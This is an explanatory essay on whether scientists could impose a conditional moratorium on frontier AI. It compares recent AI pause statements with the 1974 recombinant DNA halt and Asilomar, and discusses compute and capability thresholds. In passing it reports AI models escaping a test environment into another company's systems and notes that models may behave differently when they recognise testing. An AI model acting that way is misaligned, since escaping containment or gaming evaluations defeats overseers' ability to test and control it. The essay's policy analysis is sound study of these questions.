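# Can a scientific community impose a conditional moratorium on frontier AI development?

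## What a scientists' moratorium on AI would be, and who has called for one

A conditional moratorium is an agreed halt to one defined kind of work, lasting until stated conditions hold. Scientists have occasionally imposed one on themselves. In 1974, molecular biologists put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until they had agreed on how to do them safely. Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have proposed halts to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building more capable ones. A scientists' moratorium would bar all members of the profession from work above some level of capability, whoever employs them and even where the law allows it.

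People use the phrase "AI pause" for at least three different arrangements, and much of the public argument runs them together.

Researchers can impose a halt on themselves. Such a halt relies on a professional norm, a rule of conduct that members of an occupation expect one another to follow. The norm still applies when someone changes employers, which matters in a field where people move between companies. For example, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years on the initial training of large models at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, according to The Pioneer's *AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

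A company commitment is a promise by management to stop development if the company's own models become too dangerous. Management also decides whether they have, and it can withdraw the promise. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of its safety policy, until it can build better controls. In July 2026 it disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), several outside safety experts believed this may have crossed the critical threshold, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

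A state ban rests on law, so it covers people who disagree with it and courts can enforce it, but only within the state's borders. In the same article, The Straits Times mentioned recent legislative efforts to suspend AI progress until the United States has federal oversight.

One arrangement can lead to another, as when a government turns a professional norm into law or a company makes a promise because its staff demand one. But whether a scientific community can impose a moratorium depends on what its members will refuse to do, not on whether a company adopts a policy or a government passes a law.

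Any such moratorium needs four parts: a definition of the forbidden work, a commitment from participants that they themselves will stop, a penalty for those who carry on, and a release condition. The definition must be clear enough that researchers can tell before starting a training run whether it is forbidden. Without a penalty, the careful members of the profession leave the work to careless ones. Without a release condition, meaning what someone must show before the work may resume, a pause either becomes a permanent ban or lapses when people tire of it. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark similarly argue in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. They add that each participant must be able to verify that the others have stopped, which is hard because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

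### Who the scientific community is

The research community around frontier AI consists of company researchers, academics, professional and learned societies, and the conferences where the field presents much of its work. Companies produce most of the notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list curated by the research group Epoch AI, which has 95 notable models for 2025. Companies produced 87 of them (91.6%), companies and universities together produced five, other bodies produced two, and academia alone produced one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

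Epoch uses judgement to pick models that advanced the state of the art, are historically significant or are heavily cited, so its list doesn't include every model. Industry's share is probably even higher among the most advanced models, since companies also account for the largest training runs.

These figures matter because the traditional powers of science lie with other institutions: universities appoint and dismiss people, journals and conferences accept or refuse papers, public funders award grants, and learned societies elect fellows. A researcher at a frontier company gets a salary and computing power from the employer and may have no wish to publish, in which case a journal cannot punish the researcher by refusing papers. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 models of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training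 time of several of their most resource-intensive systems.

Academics still have some influence, because they train many of the people the companies hire and their names give public statements much of their authority. They have also begun to appeal to their own institutions. In *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026), 42 Fellows and Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, raised the matter with its president, Paul Nurse. Conferences are in a more awkward position, because they host the work that a moratorium might forbid. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, included a workshop on self-improving AI in its 2026 programme.

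The wider field may not think as the staff of the big companies do, either. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and most named something other than a threat to human existence. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two results are compatible, because a person can worry mostly about, say, disinformation and still want frontier development to slow down.

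### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop, for at least six months, "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, so that systems following them would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers said they were not calling for a pause on AI development in general.

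Kahn (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the letter by 29 March 2023. They included Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Decoder also reported signatures from Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The count eventually reached 31,810.

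The leading labs did not pause, and no government made them. Developers released 119 notable models in 2023, up from 91 the year before, according to data used by Stanford HAI. Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, before the six months were up. The letter set a minimum duration and loosely defined the systems it covered, though the signers gave no measure of what made one system "more powerful" than another. It did not include a commitment by the signers to stop their own work. Most had no part in training models of that size, so they were asking other people to stop, and the few who did work at such labs promised nothing about their own jobs.

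In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, with a different target. Its signers called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The prohibition should stay until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build such a system safely and keep it under control. This time the text included conditions for lifting the prohibition, though nobody had settled how to tell when a consensus is broad enough. The signers named no authority to impose the prohibition and no capability threshold at which it would begin.

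They were also a very different group. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's launch release, listed Bengio and fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton alongside five Nobel laureates, the retired US admiral Mike Mullen, the political strategist Steve Bannon, evangelical leaders, and Prince Harry and Meghan. One copy of the statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the group Ekō, while the institute has elsewhere listed 134,015. The institute deliberately sought a broad range of signatories. At the same time, it published a poll in which 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

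Signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause of 2023. The wording is closer to the second reading, since "prohibition" is a strong word. But Russell has a point that the burden falls on developers, who could not proceed until they had satisfied other scientists and the public.

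According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the AI policy writer Dean Ball and others objected that the signers had not explained how anyone would carry out a moratorium or addressed how hard that would be. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus comes first and motivates people to work out the specifics. That reply is reasonable for a campaign aimed at legislators, who have staff to draft the details. It helps researchers much less, because they have to know which experiments to drop if they want to comply.

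### Automated AI research and the statement of July 2026

By the summer of 2026 the argument had narrowed to automated AI research, the use of AI to do the research that produces more capable AI. Its end point would be recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor without human help.

Anthropic said in June that it had not reached that point, but it gave figures on its progress toward it. Its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In a test the company repeats for every release, a model must make the training code for a small AI system run faster. Claude made it about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, Anthropic had its agents work on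 whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best the strong model could do in about a week of work. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

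Judgement was still the models' main weakness. Anthropic's staff collected 129 cases in which a researcher had made a poor choice and asked the company's models what they would have done next. The best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In a separate set of cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

This made the question of a pause urgent. If each model speeds up work on the next, people have less time to examine one system before its successor arrives, and a halt that takes years to negotiate may come too late. The company concluded that the world should have the option to slow or pause development, and it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

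Seven weeks later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Their only request was for the US government to support international work on the technical means and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing here means intentionally slowing the growth of capabilities, without necessarily stopping it.

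The statement's page lists 1,171 signatories. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list on the code-sharing site GitHub, recorded 1,134 on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Almost half worked for Anthropic, and 267 people withheld their names. The seniority of some signatories partly made up for this. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has also argued for pacing in essays; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta; and Dean Ball, the critic of the 2025 statement, who by then headed strategic futures at OpenAI.

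Unlike most of the 2023 and 2025 signers, these people could actually stop, but they did not offer to. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes their statement as "not a call to stop". Both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to support it. A statement that employers help write and then endorse is a poor candidate for a professional norm against their main business, but it is useful evidence that worry about automated research reaches the top of the companies.

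Some signers wanted more. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped labs would start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race.

| | March 2023 | October 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in question | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Developing superintelligence | Automated AI development |
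| Request | Pause for at least six months | Prohibit it | Build tools for pacing it |
| Addressee | All AI labs, then governments | Nobody by name | The US government |
| Main signers | Academics, executives, the public | Scientists, public figures, the public | Employees of frontier AI companies |
| Signers' promise about their own work | None | None | None |
| Penalty for carrying on | None | None | None |
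| Release condition | Minimum period only | Scientific consensus and public support | None, since nothing stops |

Later appeals in 2026 mostly followed the same pattern. In September, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in AI capabilities, and urged governments to act (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). In November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) targeted one company. *Stop!* (Ralston, 2026) came closer to a scientists' moratorium. It asked "everyone building frontier AI" to stop until there is clear evidence that self-improving systems are safe, but it was one person's plea, with no pledge for readers to sign.

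Coxon, who is on the July list of signatories, left Anthropic six weeks later and urged researchers at the labs to reconsider their own part in the race. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and also signed in July, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said in the same post that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

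## How the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA worked

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists announced that they would put off some of their own experiments and asked colleagues around the world to do the same. The signers of the AI statements, by contrast, asked other people to stop. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on how the work could resume. Cobb (2025) notes in *Money and murder* that people often hold up the meeting as an example of science regulating itself.

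### The experiments that caused alarm

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry foreign genes into animal cells. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz planned a related experiment to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that biologists use because it grows easily, but that also lives in the human gut.

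Mertz described the plan at a summer course in June 1971. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by the man who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1975. Pollack feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes might escape and spread among people. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he asked other scientists, found he couldn't rule it out, and postponed the work that autumn.

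Mertz had already decided to drop her plan to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, shows how much she gave up. In June 1972 she found an easy way to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, using EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA so that the ends stick to each other. The only step left was to put the result into *E. coli*, and she might have been the first person to clone a gene, but she destroyed the material in a steriliser instead.

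In 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used EcoRI to join two plasmids that carried antibiotic resistance, and grew the hybrid in *E. coli*. Boyer described this in June at a small scientific meeting, where one listener remarked that they could now combine any DNA. The next morning, those still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. By October, Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had copied frog genes in bacteria.

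### The letter

The Academy put Berg in charge, and he gathered a small group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Peterson (2010) recounts in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* that some were ready to call for a broad halt, while others thought this would infringe on scientists' right to design their own inquiries. They had little precedent to go on, and the nearest was a 1940 agreement in which physicists outside the Axis countries stopped publishing nuclear results but continued their experiments.

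The group's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974, and also in *Nature* and the Academy's own journal. Berg signed it with David Baltimore, Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen, Ronald Davis, David Hogness, Daniel Nathans, Richard Roblin, James Watson, Sherman Weissman and Norton Zinder. They asked scientists everywhere to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to produce toxins, where those strains did not already have it;
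- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to the DNA of other viruses.

The signers disagreed about experiments that put any kind of animal DNA into bacteria, because there were many such experiments and their risks varied widely. They only asked colleagues not to undertake this work lightly. The moratorium was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the recombinant DNA from spreading. The signers also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

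So the letter had a definition, a commitment by the signers and a release condition, but it lacked the fourth part that a moratorium needs, a penalty.

The general halt lasted seven months, until the Asilomar conference closed on 27 February 1975. But according to Peterson, researchers kept holding back, with growing impatience, until the NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. Berg's own laboratory had already stopped in 1971.

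### Why it held

The field was small. Berg's invitation list for Asilomar had about 150 names, and Fredrickson counts all of them among the elite of molecular biology. They met at the same conferences and depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory, for example, was a major source of the enzyme EcoRI. When a commercial supplier shipped similar enzymes to the biologist Maxine Singer that summer, it enclosed a printed notice that customers were not to use them for the deferred experiments.

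The scientists who asked for the halt had also stopped their own research. Thirty years later, Berg (2004) argued in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that this won the public's trust, since those who raised the alarm had every incentive to carry on. It must have helped persuade other scientists too, because they were being asked to do only what their colleagues had already done.

The halt was only partly voluntary, because basic research in biology depended on public grants. The NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects in the United States, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It did not attach formal rules to its grants until 1976, but researchers in 1974 knew that it funded their work. In Britain, the Medical Research Council, a public funder, essentially banned the experiments that Berg's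 group had listed. People in Britain were already nervous because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in 1973 and killed two people.

Finally, the moratorium imposed only a small burden. Biologists who disagreed with the letter would lose some months on two kinds of experiment, but they could do related work in the meantime and expect a meeting to settle the matter. An open-ended halt would probably have met more resistance. Even at Asilomar, some participants were reluctant to call any experiment hazardous because they feared turning the moratorium into a permanent ban. Influenza researchers also chose a short term when they paused some of their work in 2012.

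### Was it "universally observed"?

Berg wrote that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine uses the same words. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, also says that everyone adhered to the moratorium.

It may well be true that scientists observed the moratorium, in the narrow sense that nobody did a deferred experiment between the letter and the conference. Yi is critical of much of the episode but gives no example of a violation. But nobody was inspecting laboratories, so the claim rests on no violation having come to light. People in the field talked to each other constantly, and a secret result would have been worth little because scientists get credit for a discovery by publishing it.

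Yi does document a race for ownership during the halt. Cohen reported the cloning method to Stanford's licensing office as an invention on 24 June 1974, a month before the letter with his and Boyer's names on it came out. Stanford filed for a patent in November, in the middle of the moratorium. The application claimed the field's basic techniques and named Cohen and Boyer as the only inventors. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had each worked with them on the key papers, refused to sign away their own claims. Morrow wrote to Berg about the patent in January 1975. Berg worried that publicity about it might derail the safety discussions at Asilomar, and most participants seem to have arrived there without knowing of it. Helling asked Cohen about the application during the conference, but Cohen refused to discuss it.

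Stanford's licensing manager, Niels Reimers, saw the difficulty and wrote that February about how it looked to file a patent while telling other scientists to "go slow". Cohen said the university had taken the initiative and that he would not profit personally. Later he argued that Stanford could use its licences to make companies follow safety rules.

None of this broke the moratorium, because filing a patent isn't an experiment and the experiments behind this one were already finished. But two of the eleven signers ended the halt with a claim to the technology that others had paused, while Mertz, who had stopped first, had none. Yi argues that Berg's earlier decision to suspend work with tumour viruses had also given Cohen and Boyer an opportunity, since they could try the same techniques on virus-free material. A halt on experiments leaves people free to compete in other ways. If AI companies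 paused their training runs, they could still buy chips, hire each other's staff and sign up customers, and each would know that the others were doing so.

### How Asilomar ended the halt

The conference opened on 24 February 1975. Peterson counts 83 molecular biologists from the United States, 50 from other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. Baltimore told them that if they could not reach a consensus, there was nobody else to turn to.

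The participants agreed that there were hazards but disagreed about what they were. Berg recalled that the debate changed when someone suggested giving each type of experiment its own risk estimate, with stricter precautions for riskier work. Participants no longer had to choose between lifting the ban and keeping it. The British biologist Sydney Brenner also proposed breeding bacteria and plasmids that could not survive outside the laboratory. Roger Dworkin, a law professor, helped the debate progress by explaining how the courts could hold scientists liable for accidents.

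The organisers were wary of holding votes they might lose, but Brenner insisted on voting, and the conference approved their document. Watson, who had signed the letter and then changed his mind, voted against it, as did Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out two principles. Researchers must build containment into the design of every experiment, and the containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. There were four levels:

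| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that don't normally exchange genes, if the result is unlikely to be more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray |
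| Moderate | Putting genes from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure that draws air inward, bacteria that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Work that could produce an organism able to cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

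Physical barriers such as airlocks keep organisms from escaping, and biological barriers ensure that any that do escape will die. Berg and colleagues thought the biological barriers were more important and expected them to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude.

Some work stayed off limits because no existing facility seemed safe enough for it. Researchers were still not to clone DNA from highly dangerous microbes, clone toxin genes, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. The statement acknowledged that its first estimates of risk were partly intuition. It called the assignments interim and proposed annual meetings to revise them.

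### From the conference to the NIH guidelines

An NIH committee then turned these principles into detailed rules. Many people thought its first draft, in the summer of 1975, was weaker than what participants had agreed at Asilomar. Berg objected, 48 biologists signed a joint protest, and the committee tightened the draft in December.

The final guidelines had four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK1, researchers used an ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK2, they needed a weakened strain of which only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to confirm that survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

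The NIH had no legal power to regulate, so its guidelines bound only its own staff and the people it funded. Private companies could ignore them until the government had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve recombinant products only if their makers had followed the guidelines. Members of Congress introduced several bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

Commercial pressure tested the rules almost at once. In early 1977, UCSF researchers racing to clone the insulin gene used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the results after they discovered the breach. Cloning natural human DNA required a P4 laboratory. Boyer, who had co-founded Genentech in 1976, legally avoided this requirement by having chemists build an insulin gene from scratch. Yi rightly presents this as companies navigating regulation, but it also removed the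 hazard, because a synthetic gene contains none of the unknown viral fragments that had worried people at Asilomar.

Workshops in 1977 and 1978 concluded that the worst fears would not come true, and the NIH began to relax the rules. Grace reports that by 2015 the rules placed few constraints on the research.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics most often complain that the agenda was too narrow. Baltimore opened the conference by excluding two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and the question of who should control research, but didn't. They did invite Jonathan Beckwith of Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. When he couldn't come, they turned down the junior colleague he suggested.

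Berg replied that human genetic engineering was still far off, that three days were barely enough to deal with the immediate hazards, and that society could take up the other questions as they became pressing. This was a fair answer on gene therapy but a poor one on commerce, which was already pressing. Berg knew that Stanford had filed its patent application three months earlier.

Others objected that scientists were judging themselves. One critic said in Time's *DOOMSDAY* that "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade". Roy Curtiss, a leading scientist in the field, warned the NIH in 1976 that people might think the researchers advising it had a vested interest. Mertz thought society, not scientists, should decide whether it benefited from a discovery.

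Berg answered that more than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who could report any disagreements once the meeting was over. Fredrickson went further at the NIH and included students, ethicists, a judge and a consumer advocate in the review of the guidelines. The NIH later reserved a third of the seats on its main committee for non-scientists. These were improvements, but they came after the scientists had decided what counted as a risk.

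Some participants came to regret speaking out. Watson turned against the moratorium soon after signing the letter, and Cohen and Boyer criticised the process. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) opens with Berg unwilling to answer when asked if he regretted speaking out. Their complaint is understandable. The conference was meant to calm people, but newspapers responded with doomsday headlines, and local councils and Congress threatened restrictions. The danger also seems not to have existed. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without a documented public health hazard.

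The defence of the moratorium is that nobody could have known this in 1974, and that finding out was worth a few months' delay. I find that convincing as a defence of the delay, but the good outcome limits the case's value as a precedent. As evidence came in, it favoured letting researchers do what they already wanted to do, so nobody learned whether molecular biologists would have kept to the halt if the evidence had supported extending it.

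### Does AI have an equivalent of containment?

*Trust in Science* (Guttinger, 2017) argues that Asilomar succeeded because it gave scientists a way to study an unknown risk safely. Scientists who stop work because of such a risk can't measure it without doing the work. Researchers therefore first used containment so that they could study the organisms without releasing them, and then used those safe conditions to find out how dangerous the organisms were.

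This can succeed only if the containment works and the experiments that fit inside it can answer the question. Guttinger thinks biologists met the first condition, at least in principle. Most scientists are satisfied that the second was met too, but some still doubt that contained experiments can show how modified organisms behave in the wild, so he concludes that we don't yet know whether it was.

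He then applies the argument to human embryos. In 2015 scientists called for a halt to clinical uses of gene editing that would pass changes on to later generations. Containment is simple here because researchers only have to avoid implanting the embryo. They can then check in the laboratory whether the editing tool cuts DNA in the right place, but they can't find out how the edit affects a person over a lifetime without implanting the embryo, which the halt forbids. Tests on mice help but don't settle the question, and drug regulators still require human trials for the same reason. Studying embryos for a few weeks longer doesn't help much either, because an edit may have effects at any age.

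Guttinger's account is better at explaining how the moratorium could end than why people obeyed it, because most of the containment did not exist until afterwards. But an AI pause looks weakest in how it would end, so his two conditions are worth applying to it.

AI developers can contain a model to some extent by running it in a closed test environment before release, and they can run and delete as many copies as they like, as biologists could with bacteria. However, a weakened bacterium dies outside the laboratory whatever anyone does, whereas software can be copied perfectly and a capable system may find a way out, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026. Developers could experiment on smaller or deliberately limited models, the equivalent of Brenner's weakened bacteria, but as with mice, the results may not carry over. For instance, the results of Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger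 models did not carry over cleanly to full scale.

The second condition is even harder to meet. A closed test can show whether a model can write a working cyberattack, but not what happens when millions of people rely on the model for years. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Tests of automated AI research can't be separated from use at all, because the dangerous use takes place inside the laboratory, and a company that runs a system to see how well it does research is already using it to do research. AI therefore has a partial equivalent of containment, which could help researchers answer some questions during a pause but could not end the pause the way Asilomar did.

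### How frontier AI differs

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | About 150 on the Asilomar invitation list | Many thousands |
| Who pays | Mostly public funders | Mostly the companies that build the systems |
| Money at stake | Little at first; Genentech raised $100,000 in 1976 | Many billions of dollars |
| Countries | Scientists from 13 countries at Asilomar | Few at the frontier, but the two main ones, the United States and China, are rivals |
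| Means needed | A well-equipped biology laboratory | Enormous computing power |
| Containment | Airlocks, and bacteria bred to die outside | Closed test environments, which models have escaped |

Once Mertz had shown how easily DNA could be joined using EcoRI, hundreds of laboratories could have done the forbidden experiments cheaply and unnoticed. An AI moratorium has the advantage of far fewer places to cover, because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model.

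Grace judged in 2015 that concern about recombinant DNA had stronger backing from leading practitioners than concern about AI did, since AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. Her judgment is out of date now that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies have signed warnings.

Money is the most serious difference. In 1974 the agencies that funded the research supported the halt, and the scientists who stopped kept their salaries and grants. A researcher at an AI company who refuses to work on frontier models is refusing to take part in the company's main business. In 2004 Berg doubted that the Asilomar model would work for newer controversies, such as stem cells and genetically modified crops, because economic self-interest and conflicts over values had become too strong. He pointed out that the biologists had settled the matter before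 an entrenched opposition could form. In AI, companies with much to lose from a halt already existed before anyone tried to arrange one.

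## Defining the work that must stop

A professional norm works only if people can tell, before they act, whether an action would break it. Molecular biologists could do this in 1974, because anyone about to join DNA from an animal virus to a plasmid knew what was in the test tube, and colleagues who heard about the experiment could judge it in the same terms. AI researchers could not do this with the limit in the 2023 letter, because nobody knows whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4" until someone has trained it. A vague limit allows everyone who wants to continue to choose the loosest reading in good faith.

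There are five main candidates for a better line.

| Line | What it measures | When researchers know the answer | Who else can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculations in a training run | Before the run | Data centre operators |
| Capability score | Results on many benchmarks | After training | Anyone with access to the model |
| Dangerous ability | Success at a specified harmful task | After training, if the testers are skilled | Government testers |
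| Automated AI research | How much of the research AI does | During the work | Almost nobody outside the company |
| Aim of superintelligence | What the developer intends | Before the work | Anyone, but only from what the developer says |

### Training compute

A limit on compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, is the easiest to check in advance because engineers can calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the planned length of the run. Lawmakers already use compute thresholds, and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the main examples: the EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models above 10²⁶. Some proposed treaties would go further and cap the compute used in training runs.

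None of the laws Ansari lists covers inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. This is a gap because developers can substitute inference for some training. A model that reasons for longer or tries a problem many times can do better without further training. Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in a model that uses more inference.

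Developers can also start from an existing model. Fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute. But distillation mostly copies abilities that a larger model already has, so it would be less of a threat once everyone had stopped building better large models.

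Better algorithms and data are a bigger problem. If they divide the compute needed for a given ability by *r* each year, a model that takes *C* operations today will take *C*/*r*ᵗ after *t* years. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that estimates of *r* run from 3 to 60. The highest comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Epoch AI gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy".

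| Yearly reduction | Compute after one year for what takes 10²⁶ today | After two years | Time until 10²⁴ is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.2 years |
| 10 times | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 1.1 years |

A compute threshold therefore has to move down every year, and researchers would have to accept that a training run allowed one year could be forbidden the next. A halt would somewhat slow the algorithmic progress that makes this necessary, since researchers also need compute to develop and test new algorithms, as *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out. Some improvements also help mainly at large scale. In one experiment that Epoch describes, a modern design was 6 times more efficient than an older one in small training runs, and 26 times more efficient in runs 30 times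 larger. Still, Barnett thinks that holding back progress for more than a few months would probably require restrictions on research as well as on training.

### Scores on capability tests

A line could follow ability itself. Single benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) are poor for this because models soon solve nearly everything in them. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model *m* has an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which reflects how widely its problems vary in difficulty. The expected result is

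score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*_b(*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and had a computer find the values that fitted them best. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests.

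Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record score of 174 on 9 November 2026, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models that don't reason this way improved by 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. If researchers agreed to stop at 181, 7 points above the current record, the field would reach that score in May 2027, six months after the record, at 14 points a year. At 6 points a year, it would take fourteen months.

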